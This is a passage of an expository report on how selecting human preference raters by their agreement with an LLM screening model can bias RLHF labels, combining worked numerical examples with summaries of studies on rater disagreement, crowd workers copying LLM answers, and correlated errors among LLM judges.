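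Nahum and colleagues then cleaned a separate set of training data by either dropping the labels that the LLMs contradicted or flipping them to the opposite answer, and fine-tuned a smaller language model on the result. At a high confidence threshold, both methods improved on the original labels, by up to 4%. Flipping worked better than dropping, possibly because it kept the training set at its full size. Dropping or flipping labels at random gave no comparable gain, so the improvement came from choosing the right labels to change.

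However, the researchers relabelled only the items where the LLMs disagreed with the original label, and accepted the other labels as correct. A mistake that both the original annotators and the LLMs made would therefore count as a correct label, both in the error rates and in the test of the retrained models.

The results suggest scoring raters only on pairs where the screening model is very confident. When the model was less confident and a person disagreed with it, the person was right more often than not. An agreement rate that counts every pair equally penalises raters for those disagreements too. The researchers did not score individual annotators, so they did not test this idea.

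### GPT-4 and the crowd in 2023

*If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 as a rater instead of using it to score raters. GPT-4 and 415 crowd workers sorted 3,177 segments of scientific abstracts into five types, such as method or finding. The best way of combining the workers' labels matched a biomedical expert's labels on 81.5% of segments, and GPT-4 matched them on 83.6%. Newer models may well do better.

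The team had also removed weak workers between batches. It checked their accuracy on ten abstracts that one of the researchers had labelled, their agreement with the majority and how often they used a rare label, then reviewed suspicious cases by hand. This left 129 of 199 workers in the group with the more advanced interface. The table gives the accuracy of that group's combined labels. Both methods estimate each worker's reliability from the pattern of answers.

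| Combining method | Crowd, all workers | Crowd, weak workers removed | With GPT-4, all workers | With GPT-4, weak workers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-coin Dawid-Skene | 51.7% | 81.5% | 87.3% | 87.5% |
| MACE | 79.8% | 80.7% | 86.9% | 87.0% |

Removing weak workers improved the first method by 30 points when it used only the crowd's labels, but by only 0.2 points when it also used GPT-4's. This may be because GPT-4's labels gave the method a consistently good set of answers to compare workers with, so it could discount the weak ones itself. He and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, a model's labels can largely replace manual screening, provided that the combining method lets good workers outvote the model.

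The team tried eight methods with two interfaces, and only the two in the table, both with the advanced interface, beat GPT-4 alone. A simple majority vote that included GPT-4 got no higher than 61%.

The gain over GPT-4 came mainly from segments that reported findings. GPT-4 recognised 78% of them, and the better of the two crowd-only results was 85%. The crowd helped because it was often right where GPT-4 was wrong, so the team could have lost much of that gain by dropping workers for disagreeing with GPT-4 about findings.

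### What the successful cases have in common

These successes don't require a_R and a_W to be exactly equal. For two raters, the difference between their agreement rates is:

m × (difference in a_R) − (1 − m) × (difference in a_W)

When m is 0.8, the more accurate rater scores higher if their lead on the items the model gets right is more than a quarter of their lead on the items it gets wrong. A careful rater easily meets this condition against a random clicker, because the clicker does badly on both kinds of item. The expert from the earlier example fails it against the follower, because the expert is 80 points ahead on the items the model gets wrong but 5 points behind on the rest.

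The unreliable raters in these studies mostly guessed, ignored the question or misunderstood the task, and their mistakes had little to do with which items are hard for a model. The tasks also had fairly settled answers, such as a person's age or the objects in a photograph. Researchers could check the results against those answers, expert labels or a manual review.

The model must also judge reasonably well compared with the people it screens. Current evidence suggests that LLMs often do, at least when screening ordinary crowd workers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), LLMs agreed with human coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other, on both the more and the less reliable tasks, while crowd workers agreed with the coders less. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports that crowd workers who had passed a qualification test made about as many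 errors as LLMs when marking passages of text. Agreement among the crowd workers that Nahum and colleagues hired with minimal screening was barely above chance (kappa = 0.07). A model is a less suitable standard for specialists, such as the dietitians and psychologists who disagreed with GPT-4.

Preference data meets these conditions only in part, because pairs that differmainly in tone, or in how cautious their medical advice is, often have no settled correct choice. A rater who often disagrees with the model on those pairs may be careless, or may have a considered preference that differs from the model's ratings.

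## What variation in preference labels does the selection remove?

Two raters may choose different responses to the same prompt for several reasons. One may have misread a response or clicked on the wrong side. The item may be ambiguous enough that the same person could choose differently on another day. Or the raters may want different things from an assistant, and will then probably disagree on similar pairs too. Selecting raters by agreement with a model makes the remaining labels more uniform, but whether this improves them depends on what caused the disagreement it removes.

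### Slips, ambiguous items and lasting differences

Some disagreements disappear when people discuss them. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes an earlier OpenAI project in which researchers compared machine-written summaries. The researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% after discussing them. The discussions presumably brought out details that someone had missed, although some people may have given way to a colleague.

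People also contradict themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Leaving ties aside, a 68% rate could come from a person with settled preferences who chooses the wrong response by mistake one time in five, or from a person who makes no mistakes but has no preference on 64% of the pairs and picks at random on those.

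Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for the second pattern in PRISM, a dataset in which people score model responses. They examined 44 cases in which one person's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They concluded that the person had no real preference in 25 of these cases. One annotator, for example, scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, they thought the person had formed a preference on the spot. For example, a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model can seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

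*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that a rater's state shifts during the work and distorts the labels systematically. If tired raters tended to choose the shorter response, for instance, collecting more labels from them would not cancel the error.

Lasting differences can reflect expertise as well as taste. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) attributes disagreement among mental health experts to different clinical philosophies and argues that averaging cannot resolve it. Raters may also interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both can rate consistently, and clearer instructions might remove their disagreement.

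Suppose three raters disagree with the screening model for different reasons, but each matches it on 75% of pairs:

- The first shares all the model's preferences but slips on a quarter of the pairs.
- The second agrees with the model on half the pairs and finds the rest too close to call, so picks at random.
- The third never slips but likes short answers, and on a quarter of the pairs the model prefers the longer one.

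A cutoff of 0.80 drops all three. If they labelled the same pairs again, they would repeat 62.5%, 75% and 100% of their choices respectively, but the agreement rate does not measure this consistency. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes a similar limit in models that give each annotator a single reliability value, because that value is the same in every context.

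### From a 60/40 split to a 90/10 split

Suppose 100 raters label one pair, and 60 choose the response that the screening model prefers. Developers then drop the raters who have low rates of agreement with the model across all their work. On this pair, they keep 54 of the 60 and 6 of the 40 who chose the other response.

| | All raters | Retained pool |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the model's preferred response | 60 | 54 |
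| Choose the other response | 40 | 6 |
| Split | 60/40 | 90/10 |
| Label variance | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Reward gap that best fits the labels | 0.41 | 2.20 |

The label variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of raters who choose the model's preferred response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting difference in reward between the two responses is the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A reward model fitted to the retained labels will therefore favour the preferred response as strongly as if nine in ten people preferred it.

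The cut keeps 90% of the raters who agreed with the model and 15% of those who disagreed. This multiplies the odds in favor of the model's choice by six and adds log 6, or 1.79, to the reward gap, whatever the original split. With these retention rates, the model's choice gets a majority on any pair where more than one rater in seven picked it. If only 40 of the 100 raters had agreed with the model, the cut would have left 36 of them and 9 of the 60 who disagreed, giving 80% of the labels to the response that most raters rejected.

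The retention rates are this unequal because the 40 raters who disagree with the model on this pair are assumed to disagree with it often on other pairs too. If all raters were equally likely to make mistakes and these 40 had made one here by chance, their agreement rates would be about the same as the others', so the cut would remove similar shares of both sides and leave the split near 60/40. The same would happen if every rater chose at random on this pair. Selecting raters therefore mainly removes variation that comes from consistent differences between raters, such as habitual carelessness or a lasting preference.

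More labels do not restore the original split. With 60 labels, the retained pool's 90% share has a standard error of about 3.9 percentage points. If developers started with 10,000 raters and kept 6,000 at the same rates, the standard error would fall to about 0.4 points, but the share would still be 90%. The larger sample reduces variance. If developers want to know what the original raters prefer, the 30-point difference from the original share is bias, which more labels do not reduce.

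The usual quality checks can make this harder to notice. Two raters drawn at random agree on this pair 52% of the time in the original group and 82% of the time in the retained pool. But the standard error of the estimated reward gap rises from 0.20 to 0.43, because there are fewer labels and only six on the minority side.

Whether the 30 points are an error depends on why the 40 raters disagreed with the model. A 60/40 split could arise if 20 people read both responses and all chose the one the model preferred, while 80 clicked at random. Removing the random clickers would then bring the labels closer to what attentive people think. If the 40 had instead read both responses and wanted a shorter answer, removing them would make the labels misrepresent what people want.

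### What developers removed from preference datasets

Developers were removing contested labels before anyone had established why annotators disagreed. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five annotators compare each pair of responses on a scale from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie. They kept the three most similar annotations for each pair and excluded the 10% of pairs where those three still differed by more than two points. They also excluded the 22% whose average rounded to zero. For example, a pair would be excluded if two of the three annotations slightly favored one response and the third slightly favored the other.

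Agreement between annotators, measured by a form of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily, rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after the first two steps and to 0.878 after the third. Some of that increase was inevitable, because the procedure deletes the annotations that differ most and then measures agreement among the rest. Data was removed because nobody could estimate the true preference confidently and because near-zero averages might add noise. A reward model trained on the remaining data scored 94.1 on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, and ranked first among more than 140 models in October 2024. Each RewardBench pair has one response marked as correct, so the test suits a reward model trained on clear cases.

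Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, counted 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2's original helpfulness ratings and 39% of pairs in MultiPref as contested. They read samples of the contested pairs from both datasets and recorded every likely cause of each disagreement. Response length played a part in 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases and 38% of the MultiPref cases, and vague prompts in about a fifth of each. Errors in the responses, which raters can miss or weigh differently, appeared in 24% and 14%, respectively. The researchers attributed most disagreement to people's preferences rather than to annotator mistakes.

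They also found that ordinary reward models scored contested pairs much like clear ones. Using a small reward gap to identify contested pairs gave an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training on every individual label instead of the majority vote did not help. The jump from 0.41 to 2.20 in the example was calculated for one pair in isolation, but a real reward model generalises from many pairs and may be overconfident about a 60/40 pair even before any selection.

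A reward model can recover some of this information if its training data includes dissenting labels. Zhang and colleagues trained one on such data to predict both the average opinion and its spread. It scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy in predicting preferences. If developers trained the same kind of model on labels from like-minded raters, it would learn to predict little disagreement.

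### Does training on agreed pairs work better?

Gooding and Mansoor tested this in 2023 with summaries. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from existing labels: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced range and one chosen at random. The balanced set produced the most accurate reward model on held-out comparisons, and the lowest-agreement set produced the least accurate by a clear margin.

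They then checked how closely each reward model's scores matched experts' ratings of other summaries. The table gives the rank correlation (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation) for each model's most accurate version.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
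| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The high-agreement set worked best for factual consistency, while the balanced set was best for coherence and for selecting important content. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that people agree most when one summary is obviously better, so a reward model trained on those comparisons may learn superficial signs of quality. The study covered only one task, with small training sets, and the random set closely resembled the balanced one.

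Keeping some disagreement also worked better in later tests, but the amount of training data could explain much of the difference. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, trained seven language models directly on people's toxicity ratings, without a separate reward model. On their measure, toxicity fell by 0.242 with every rating, 0.158 with majority votes and 0.039 with only the responses on which all raters agreed. However, raters gave different scores to about 85% of the responses, so requiring full agreement left only about 260 of 1,761 for training. Using every rating also provided about three times as much data as majority voting.

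*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a social chat product built on Llama 3.1, compared unanimous labels with all labels and with one random label per pair. Data with lower agreement was effective for this product, though factual tasks may need stricter agreement. The team kept only high-consensus annotations for deciding when the chatbot should generate an image. These experiments selected pairs or changed how labels were combined, but none selected raters by their agreement with a model.

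### Weighting by reliability and removing inconsistent raters

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues presented a method that weights pairs by consensus among reliable annotators. They tested it on two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using three versions of preference optimization, which trains an assistant on preference labels without a separate reward model. With two base models and three benchmark scores, this made 36 comparisons with standard training. The weighted version did better in 32 of them, and 15 of those gains were statistically significant. In the other four, it did worse by at most 1.1 points.

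The gain from reliability weighting varied widely. With direct preference optimization, a common training method, it raised one Llama model trained on MultiPref from 43.7% to 46.6% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The largest gains came with SimPO, a less stable method. On HelpSteer2, standard SimPO lowered the Llama model's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% before training to 6.1%. With reliability weighting, the score after training was 26.1%.

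In the first of these Llama experiments, most of the gain came from estimating annotators' reliability and using it to infer the preferred response. The score was 42.5% without that step, slightly below standard training, and 45.4% without the consensus weights. The reliability estimates also raised the share of pairs classed as ties from about 12% to 29% on MultiPref and 32% on HelpSteer2. Training leaves out ties, so part of the method's effect was to remove contested pairs.

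HelpSteer2 has no annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of annotations as one person. Its results are therefore weak evidence about assessing individual raters. The benchmarks also use LLM judges, which may not penalise a model for being decisive where people are divided. When Zhang and colleagues tested Arena-Hard's judging instructions on MultiPref, the judge picked a winner on 73.8% of contested pairs and 73.1% of clear ones.

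Ghafouri and colleagues (2026) found that removing the most inconsistent annotators from the PluriHarms dataset reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. In this dataset, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Some gave very different scores to prompts with similar meanings. For example, one rated instructions for sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

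The less consistent half of the annotators also gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points lower on average, so removing them changes the average as well as the spread. The paper's abstract describes the 13 points as the effect of filtering, but its results section reports them as the difference between the two halves. If both halves rated similar prompts, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that amount. Some of the link between consistency and higher ratings may come from the scale itself, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

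Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models. They compared each annotator's answers with that annotator's other answers and, like Huang and colleagues, did not select raters by agreement with a model.

### When is lost dissent lost noise?

The 40 raters in the example may be a nuisance or the main finding, depending on why developers hired raters. Coyne distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgments from those who supply evidence or hold authority of their own, and gives different rules for each role.

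If the raters' job is to apply the designers' judgments, the designers can overrule any label they disagree with, whether the rater made a mistake or held a considered view. This justifies excluding raters who disagree with the screening model only to the extent that the model reproduces the designers' judgments.

Raters who supply evidence about a fact are trying to reach a correct answer. Coyne recommends choosing them for relevant expertise and thinks a single verdict per pair is usually enough. Dropping the raters with low agreement scores removes noise if those raters are generally less accurate. But if the model is wrong on this pair, dropping them reduces the number of labels that would correct it from 40 to 6.

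When the labels are evidence about a community's preferences, however, developers want to know the split itself. If the 100 raters represent the community, the correct figure is 60%, and a dataset that gives 90% is wrong even if every retained rater is careful. For this purpose, Coyne recommends recording proportions instead of a single winner, and advises against using agreement between raters as a check on quality.

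When raters have authority as representatives of the public, screening can change the outcome of their vote. The cut in the example can turn a 60% majority against the model's choice into an 80% majority for it. Coyne also warns that developers who present such labels as the public's judgment, while keeping much of the control, may appear to hand over responsibility that they still hold.

One dataset can involve several of these roles. Whether a discounted shirt originally cost $100 is a matter of fact, but how warm the explanation should be is partly a matter of taste. Coyne's main recommendation is to divide annotation into separate dimensions and treat each according to its purpose. An overall agreement rate combines these dimensions, so a rater who is always right about arithmetic can be excluded for disagreeing with the model about tone.

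### The case for consistent labels

Consistent labels have a real statistical advantage when developers can afford only one label per pair. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, start from the fact that training then treats the chosen response as if everyone had chosen it. Suppose a share p of people, at least half, would choose that response. The ideal penalty would count both choices in proportion, and the actual penalty differs from it by (1 − p) times the reward gap. Averaged over a dataset, the squared error is:

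[variance of p + (1 − average p)²] × average squared reward gap

For the same reward gap, a pair with p = 0.9 contributes one sixteenth as much error as a pair with p = 0.6. Collecting more labels would also solve the problem, but Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating a share between 30% and 70% to within 10 points would take between 28 and 97 labels per pair, depending on the desired confidence. They consider this too expensive and propose keeping the clearer pairs instead.

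To find those pairs, they trained an initial reward model on all the data and dropped the pairs with the smallest reward gaps. They checked the gaps by having GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on more than half of the pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, compared with fewer than 40% in the fifth with the smallest. Three language models did better when trained with the filtered data than with the full data.

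This argument supports choosing clear pairs, but it doesn't carry over directly to choosing raters. Keeping a pair on which 90% of people already agree leaves p unchanged. If developers instead cut raters until a 60/40 pair becomes 90/10, p changes only within the retained pool, where the factor (1 − p)² falls from 0.16 to 0.01. Among the original raters, 40% would still reject the model's choice, so the factor for a label that matches it remains 0.16. The calculation supports cutting raters only if developers want the reward model to learn the retained pool's preferences.

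Even for choosing pairs, the evidence is limited. Lin and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the trained models, so some of the improvement may be closer agreement with GPT-4. Their experiments concerned helpfulness and harmlessness, but in Gooding and Mansoor's study of summaries, the most accurate reward model learned from both close and clear comparisons.

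## Why do the remaining errors resemble the model's?

On pairs that have a correct answer, selecting raters can reduce the number of errors while increasing the share that match the screening model's. For example, suppose a large pool has equal numbers of the three types of hypothetical rater described earlier: experts (90% accurate), careless raters (70%) and followers, who make nearly all of the model's mistakes. The screening model is again right on 80% of items. The table shows the labels that remain after different kinds of selection.

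| Retained pool | Accuracy | Accuracy where the model is wrong | Mean agreement with the model | Share of errors the model also makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All raters, equal weight | 0.793 | 0.567 | 0.767 | 42% |
| Weighted by A | 0.797 | 0.519 | 0.789 | 47% |
| Weighted by 2A − 1 | 0.804 | 0.430 | 0.832 | 58% |
| Cut at 0.70 | 0.840 | 0.500 | 0.840 | 63% |
| Cut at 0.80 | 0.780 | 0.100 | 0.940 | 82% |

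The cut at 0.70 removes only the careless raters and raises accuracy by almost five points, but it increases errors on the items the model gets wrong. Careless raters are right on 70% of those items, while the experts and followers who stay average 50%. Out of every 100 labels, errors on the items the model gets wrong rise from 8.7 to 10, while errors on the items it gets right fall from 12 to 6. The cut at 0.80 leaves only followers. Accuracy is then slightly lower than with no cut, and correct labels on the items the model gets wrong fall from 11.3 per 100 to 2.

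Dropping the lowest-scoring raters or giving them less weight always raises mean agreement with the model, so the rise in every row is not evidence that the labels improved. With the cut at 0.70, nearly two thirds of the rise in agreement reflects better accuracy, and the rest comes from fewer corrections and more shared errors. With the cut at 0.80, agreement rises by 17 points while accuracy falls by one point.

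The result depends on the mix of raters. In a pool of experts and careless raters with no followers, the cut at 0.70 would raise accuracy on the model's mistakes from 0.80 to 0.90. With all three kinds of rater, the cut lowers that accuracy only if followers make up more than a quarter of the raters who stay. More generally, weighting by agreement removes corrections when raters who agree with the model more often tend to be less accurate on the items it gets wrong. Without an answer key, developers can't easily check whether their own raters show this pattern.

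### Raters who come to match the model

The raters in this example judge as they did before, so selection changes the labels only by changing who gives them. Shared errors can also increase because raters adapt, either by consulting a model or by learning that they get less work when they disagree with it.

Suppose an expert copies the screening model on a random quarter of items and judges the rest as before. The expert's agreement rate rises from 0.74 to 0.805, enough to pass a threshold of 0.80. Overall accuracy falls only from 0.90 to 0.875, but accuracy on the items the model gets wrong falls from 0.90 to 0.675. A careless rater who copies the model on half the items also passes the threshold and becomes more accurate overall (0.75 instead of 0.70), but gives half as many corrective labels as before.

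The best recent evidence that people adapt in this way comes from an experiment in which they could see a model's answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowd workers to tag excerpts from community conversations with themes, such as a speaker's reasons for getting vaccinated. Five workers tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. Without assistance, majorities chose 40% of the tags GPT-4 had given the same excerpts. Among other workers, who saw GPT-4's suggestions, majorities chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the interface displayed the suggestions. The number of excerpts tagged with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 without suggestions to 19 with them.

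The workers failed about 12% of the questions that tested their understanding of the task, with no significant difference between those who saw suggestions and those who didn't. So they had not stopped paying attention, and checks of this kind would not have caught the change.

The experiment was large and pre-registered, so it is strong evidence that visible suggestions pull labels towards a model. It is weaker evidence about selecting raters, because the task was subjective tagging instead of choosing between two responses, and the workers earned nothing extra for matching GPT-4. There was also no independent answer key, so some of the change may have come from workers accepting good tags they had overlooked. Schroeder and colleagues leave the effect of different pay schemes to future work. Raters who want to keep their jobs could plausibly drift towards a screening model they can't see,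 but this is still conjecture.

Raters who can't see the screening model's choices may still ask an LLM of their own, and estimates of how often crowd workers do so vary widely:

- For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), researchers recruited 2,500 workers on Prolific, a platform used mainly by academics. Of those asked directly, 11.3% said they had ever used AI to help with a submission. Chat histories donated by frequent ChatGPT users showed that many had done so at least once, but few on a substantial share of their work.
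- *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports the results of running the same five-minute survey on two platforms, with about 50 people on each. Detection checks flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk.
- *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had noticed answers written by an LLM, which leaves out any they failed to notice.

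None of these figures measures how often preference raters let an LLM choose between two responses. Copying a choice takes less effort than copying an essay and leaves no text to inspect, but preference raters may work under contracts and supervision that casual survey participants don't have. Even if copying is rare, selecting raters by agreement can increase the share who copy, because they can pass agreement thresholds that independent experts fail. Ordinary review may not remove them either. In the donated chat histories, 60 AI-assisted submissions had a known payment decision and instructions that explicitly banned AI, and researchers had paid for all of them.

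Some ways of copying are also harder to detect than others. In tests with simulated cheats, the score that Zhang and colleagues proposed could identify workers who copied on a fixed share of tasks, whatever the task. The researchers warn that it may take many known correct answers to detect a worker who first forms a judgment and then decides when to report the LLM's answer. An expert who gives way only when unsure is more like this second kind of worker.

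### How many independent opinions does a pool hold?

Developers often collect several labels for the same pair so that one rater's mistake is outvoted by the others' correct choices. This works less well if the raters make their mistakes on the same pairs. A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent raters whose average would be as precise as that of n raters with correlated errors:

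effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

Here c is the average correlation between two raters' errors. It is 0 if raters err independently and 1 if they always make mistakes on the same items. The formula holds because correlation multiplies the variance of the raters' average by 1 + (n − 1)c, which has the same effect as dividing the number of raters by that factor. With c = 0.4, nine raters are equivalent to 9 / 4.2, or about two, independent raters. Adding more raters barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/c, which is 2.5.

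The mixed pool shows how selection raises c. We assume that raters err independently given whether the screening model is right on the item, and we draw nine raters at random for each pair.

| Retained pool | Accuracy of one label | Correlation of errors (c) | Effective votes from nine raters | Accuracy of the majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All raters | 79.3% | 0.08 | 5.5 | 92.8% |
| Cut at 0.70 | 84.0% | 0.22 | 3.3 | 90.0% |
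| Cut at 0.80 | 78.0% | 0.67 | 1.4 | 80.0% |

The cut at 0.70 makes a single label more accurate but the majority vote less accurate. The full pool's majority is already correct more than 99% of the time on items the screening model gets right, so the cut can improve little there. On items the model gets wrong, the cut lowers the majority's accuracy from 66% to 50%. After the cut at 0.80, the majority matches the model's choice almost every time. Whether a cut helps therefore depends partly on how many labels developers collect for each pair.

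In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This report has no comparable measurements for raters selected by agreement with a model.

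When raters choose between two responses, any two who both mislabel a pair have made the same wrong choice, so the similarity of their errors depends on how often they mislabel the same pairs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap for nine LLMs from seven model families. On 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. On 1,000 response pairs from RewardBench, which are closer to preference labels, the correlation was 0.44 and the nine were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes.

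Using models from different companies lowered the correlation only slightly. On the sentence questions, the average correlation was 0.39 between families and about 0.05 higher within them. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. A rater who consults one company's assistant may therefore repeat many of the mistakes made by another company's screening model. Prompting the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

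Kohli also estimated that ten human labels per item count as 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice the figure for the models. The comparison is rough because the human estimate draws labels from the pooled answers of 100 annotators and treats the annotators as interchangeable, so it can't detect groups of people who share a bias. The reference answers were also decided by a majority vote of people, and some items had no clear answer. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation, because the nine models still counted as only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

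Correlated errors also make a unanimous vote weaker evidence. When all nine models agreed on a sentence question, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Nine followers would all support the screening model's choice on 63% of the items it gets right and 39% of the items it gets wrong, so their unanimous support raises the chance that the model is right only from 80% to 87%. If nine experts all supported the model's choice, it would almost certainly be right.

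Weighting judges by their estimated reliability doesn't necessarily solve this, because it can treat a mistake that most of them share as the correct answer. Kohli found that the Dawid-Skene method, which weights judges this way, was right 70.7% of the time on the models' sentence answers, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority.

### When repeated checks make a wrong label look certain

Developers may ask someone else to check an uncertain label. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study what happens when the people or models doing the checking share a bias. In their example, a rater prefers the longer of two responses, although it is worse. A second and a third judge, who also favour length, then confirm the label.

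They describe each check, which they call an inspection, with two numbers. The strength, w, is how well a judge can tell a right label from a wrong one. The pull, d, is how far the bias pushes a judge towards supporting the existing label. The log odds that a judge supports the label are:

- w, if the label is right and no bias is active
- −w + d, if the label is wrong and a bias favours it

Suppose w is 1 and d is 2. Both expressions then equal 1, so a judge supports the label 73% of the time in either case. After 20 inspections of a wrong label, about 15 judges should support it and 5 should object. A developer who ignores the bias treats these judgments as independent, multiplying the odds that the label is right by 2.7 for each supporter and dividing them by 2.7 for each objector. Starting from even odds, the developer ends at about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong label. Yang and colleagues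 prove that whenever d is greater than w, judges support a wrong label more often than they object to it, so with enough inspections the developer becomes arbitrarily sure of it.

The JABER method avoids this false certainty by tracking the probability of each combination of a right or wrong label with an active or inactive bias. But when d is exactly 2w, more inspections still can't establish whether the label is right, because a right label with no bias and a wrong label with a bias produce the same pattern of support. If a developer initially gives the label a 70% chance of being right and the bias a 30% chance of being active, the probability that the label is right settles at about 84%, however many judges inspect it. When d is close to 2w, each inspection provides very little information.

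A fresh label, from a judge who chooses between the responses instead of reviewing an existing choice, can distinguish between the two explanations if the bias affects it differently. At this same point, that means its ratio of pull to strength must differ from the ratio for inspections. With a strength of 1 and a pull of 0.5, for example, a fresh label would match a right label 73% of the time but a wrong one only 38% of the time. With a pull of 2, it would match both equally often and so add no information. This suggests that relabelling a pair with another rater from a retained pool may achieve little if the raters in that pool share the model's mistakes.

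One of the paper's tests illustrates the difference between a new label and a new source of evidence. The test used LLMs to judge factual claims, each with an initial label that was either correct or deliberately wrong. One claim was that *The Hobbit* did not come out on 21 September 1937. It did come out that day, so the initial label, "false", was correct. The researchers gave the judges a background note with the wrong date, 22 September. A judge inspecting the label relied on the note, and so did the LLM that supplied a new label, which replaced the right answer with a wrong one. JABER estimated a 0.756 probability that the new label was correct, but still ran a final check. The model that did this check retrieved its own evidence without seeing the note, and restored the right answer.

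Inspections can be nearly this uninformative even without a planted note. Yang and colleagues examined existing LLM judgments on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark that compares model judgments with human preferences between responses. Follow-up judgments supported the initial choice 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% of the time when it was wrong.

JABER's measured gains are modest. The tests score each method by its loss, which is the cost of checks plus penalties for wrong or unresolved labels.

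| Test | Compared with tracking correctness and bias separately | Compared with planning one step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations, high penalty for errors | 4.65% lower loss | 10.05% lower loss |
| 40 factual claims | 2.67% lower loss | 16.99% lower loss |

Neither JABER nor the two methods in the table made any errors on the 40 claims, so the savings came from fewer or cheaper checks. Updating as if the judgments were independent led to one error. A fixed order of checks, chosen in advance with the same probability model, did exactly as well as JABER. With smaller penalties, JABER's loss was 19% higher than that of the method that tracks correctness and bias separately. The simulations also assume that the strength of the biases is known, but developers would have to estimate it. The theorems explain the danger of correlated checks well, but the experiments provide only limited evidence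 that JABER is worth its complexity.

### Testing with labels from the same pool

A test set can hide these problems if the same retained pool labels it. Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy by how often it prefers the response that raters chose. Suppose they use single labels from the mixed pool to compare the screening model with a hypothetical reward model that is always right.

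| Source of the test labels | Score of a perfect reward model | Score of the screening model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 100% | 80.0% |
| All raters | 79.3% | 76.7% |
| Cut at 0.70 | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Cut at 0.80 | 78.0% | 94.0% |

The full pool's labels are noisy but correctly rank the perfect reward model above the screening model. After the cut at 0.70, the models tie. After the cut at 0.80, the screening model scores 16 points higher, and a developer would reject the perfect model. The perfect model scores higher only if the test labels are right more than half the time on the items the screening model gets wrong. Collecting more labels from the same pool doesn't fix the ranking. If the test label is the majority vote of nine followers, the perfect model scores 80% and the screening model almost 100%.

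Holding out some pairs or raters at random doesn't reveal the raters' shared mistakes either, because the held-out labels come from people who passed the same screen. Such a split tests only whether the reward model has learned the retained raters' judgments, including the mistaken ones.

Research on LLM judges has found the same distortion. Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grading model, because wrong answers that matched its own counted as correct, and understated the accuracy of stronger models, because right answers counted as wrong when the grading model had got the question wrong. Some widely used tests have a version of this problem. Kohli chose the original RewardBench over its successor because several categories in the newer version take their correct answers partly from LLMs, including the model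 families under test.

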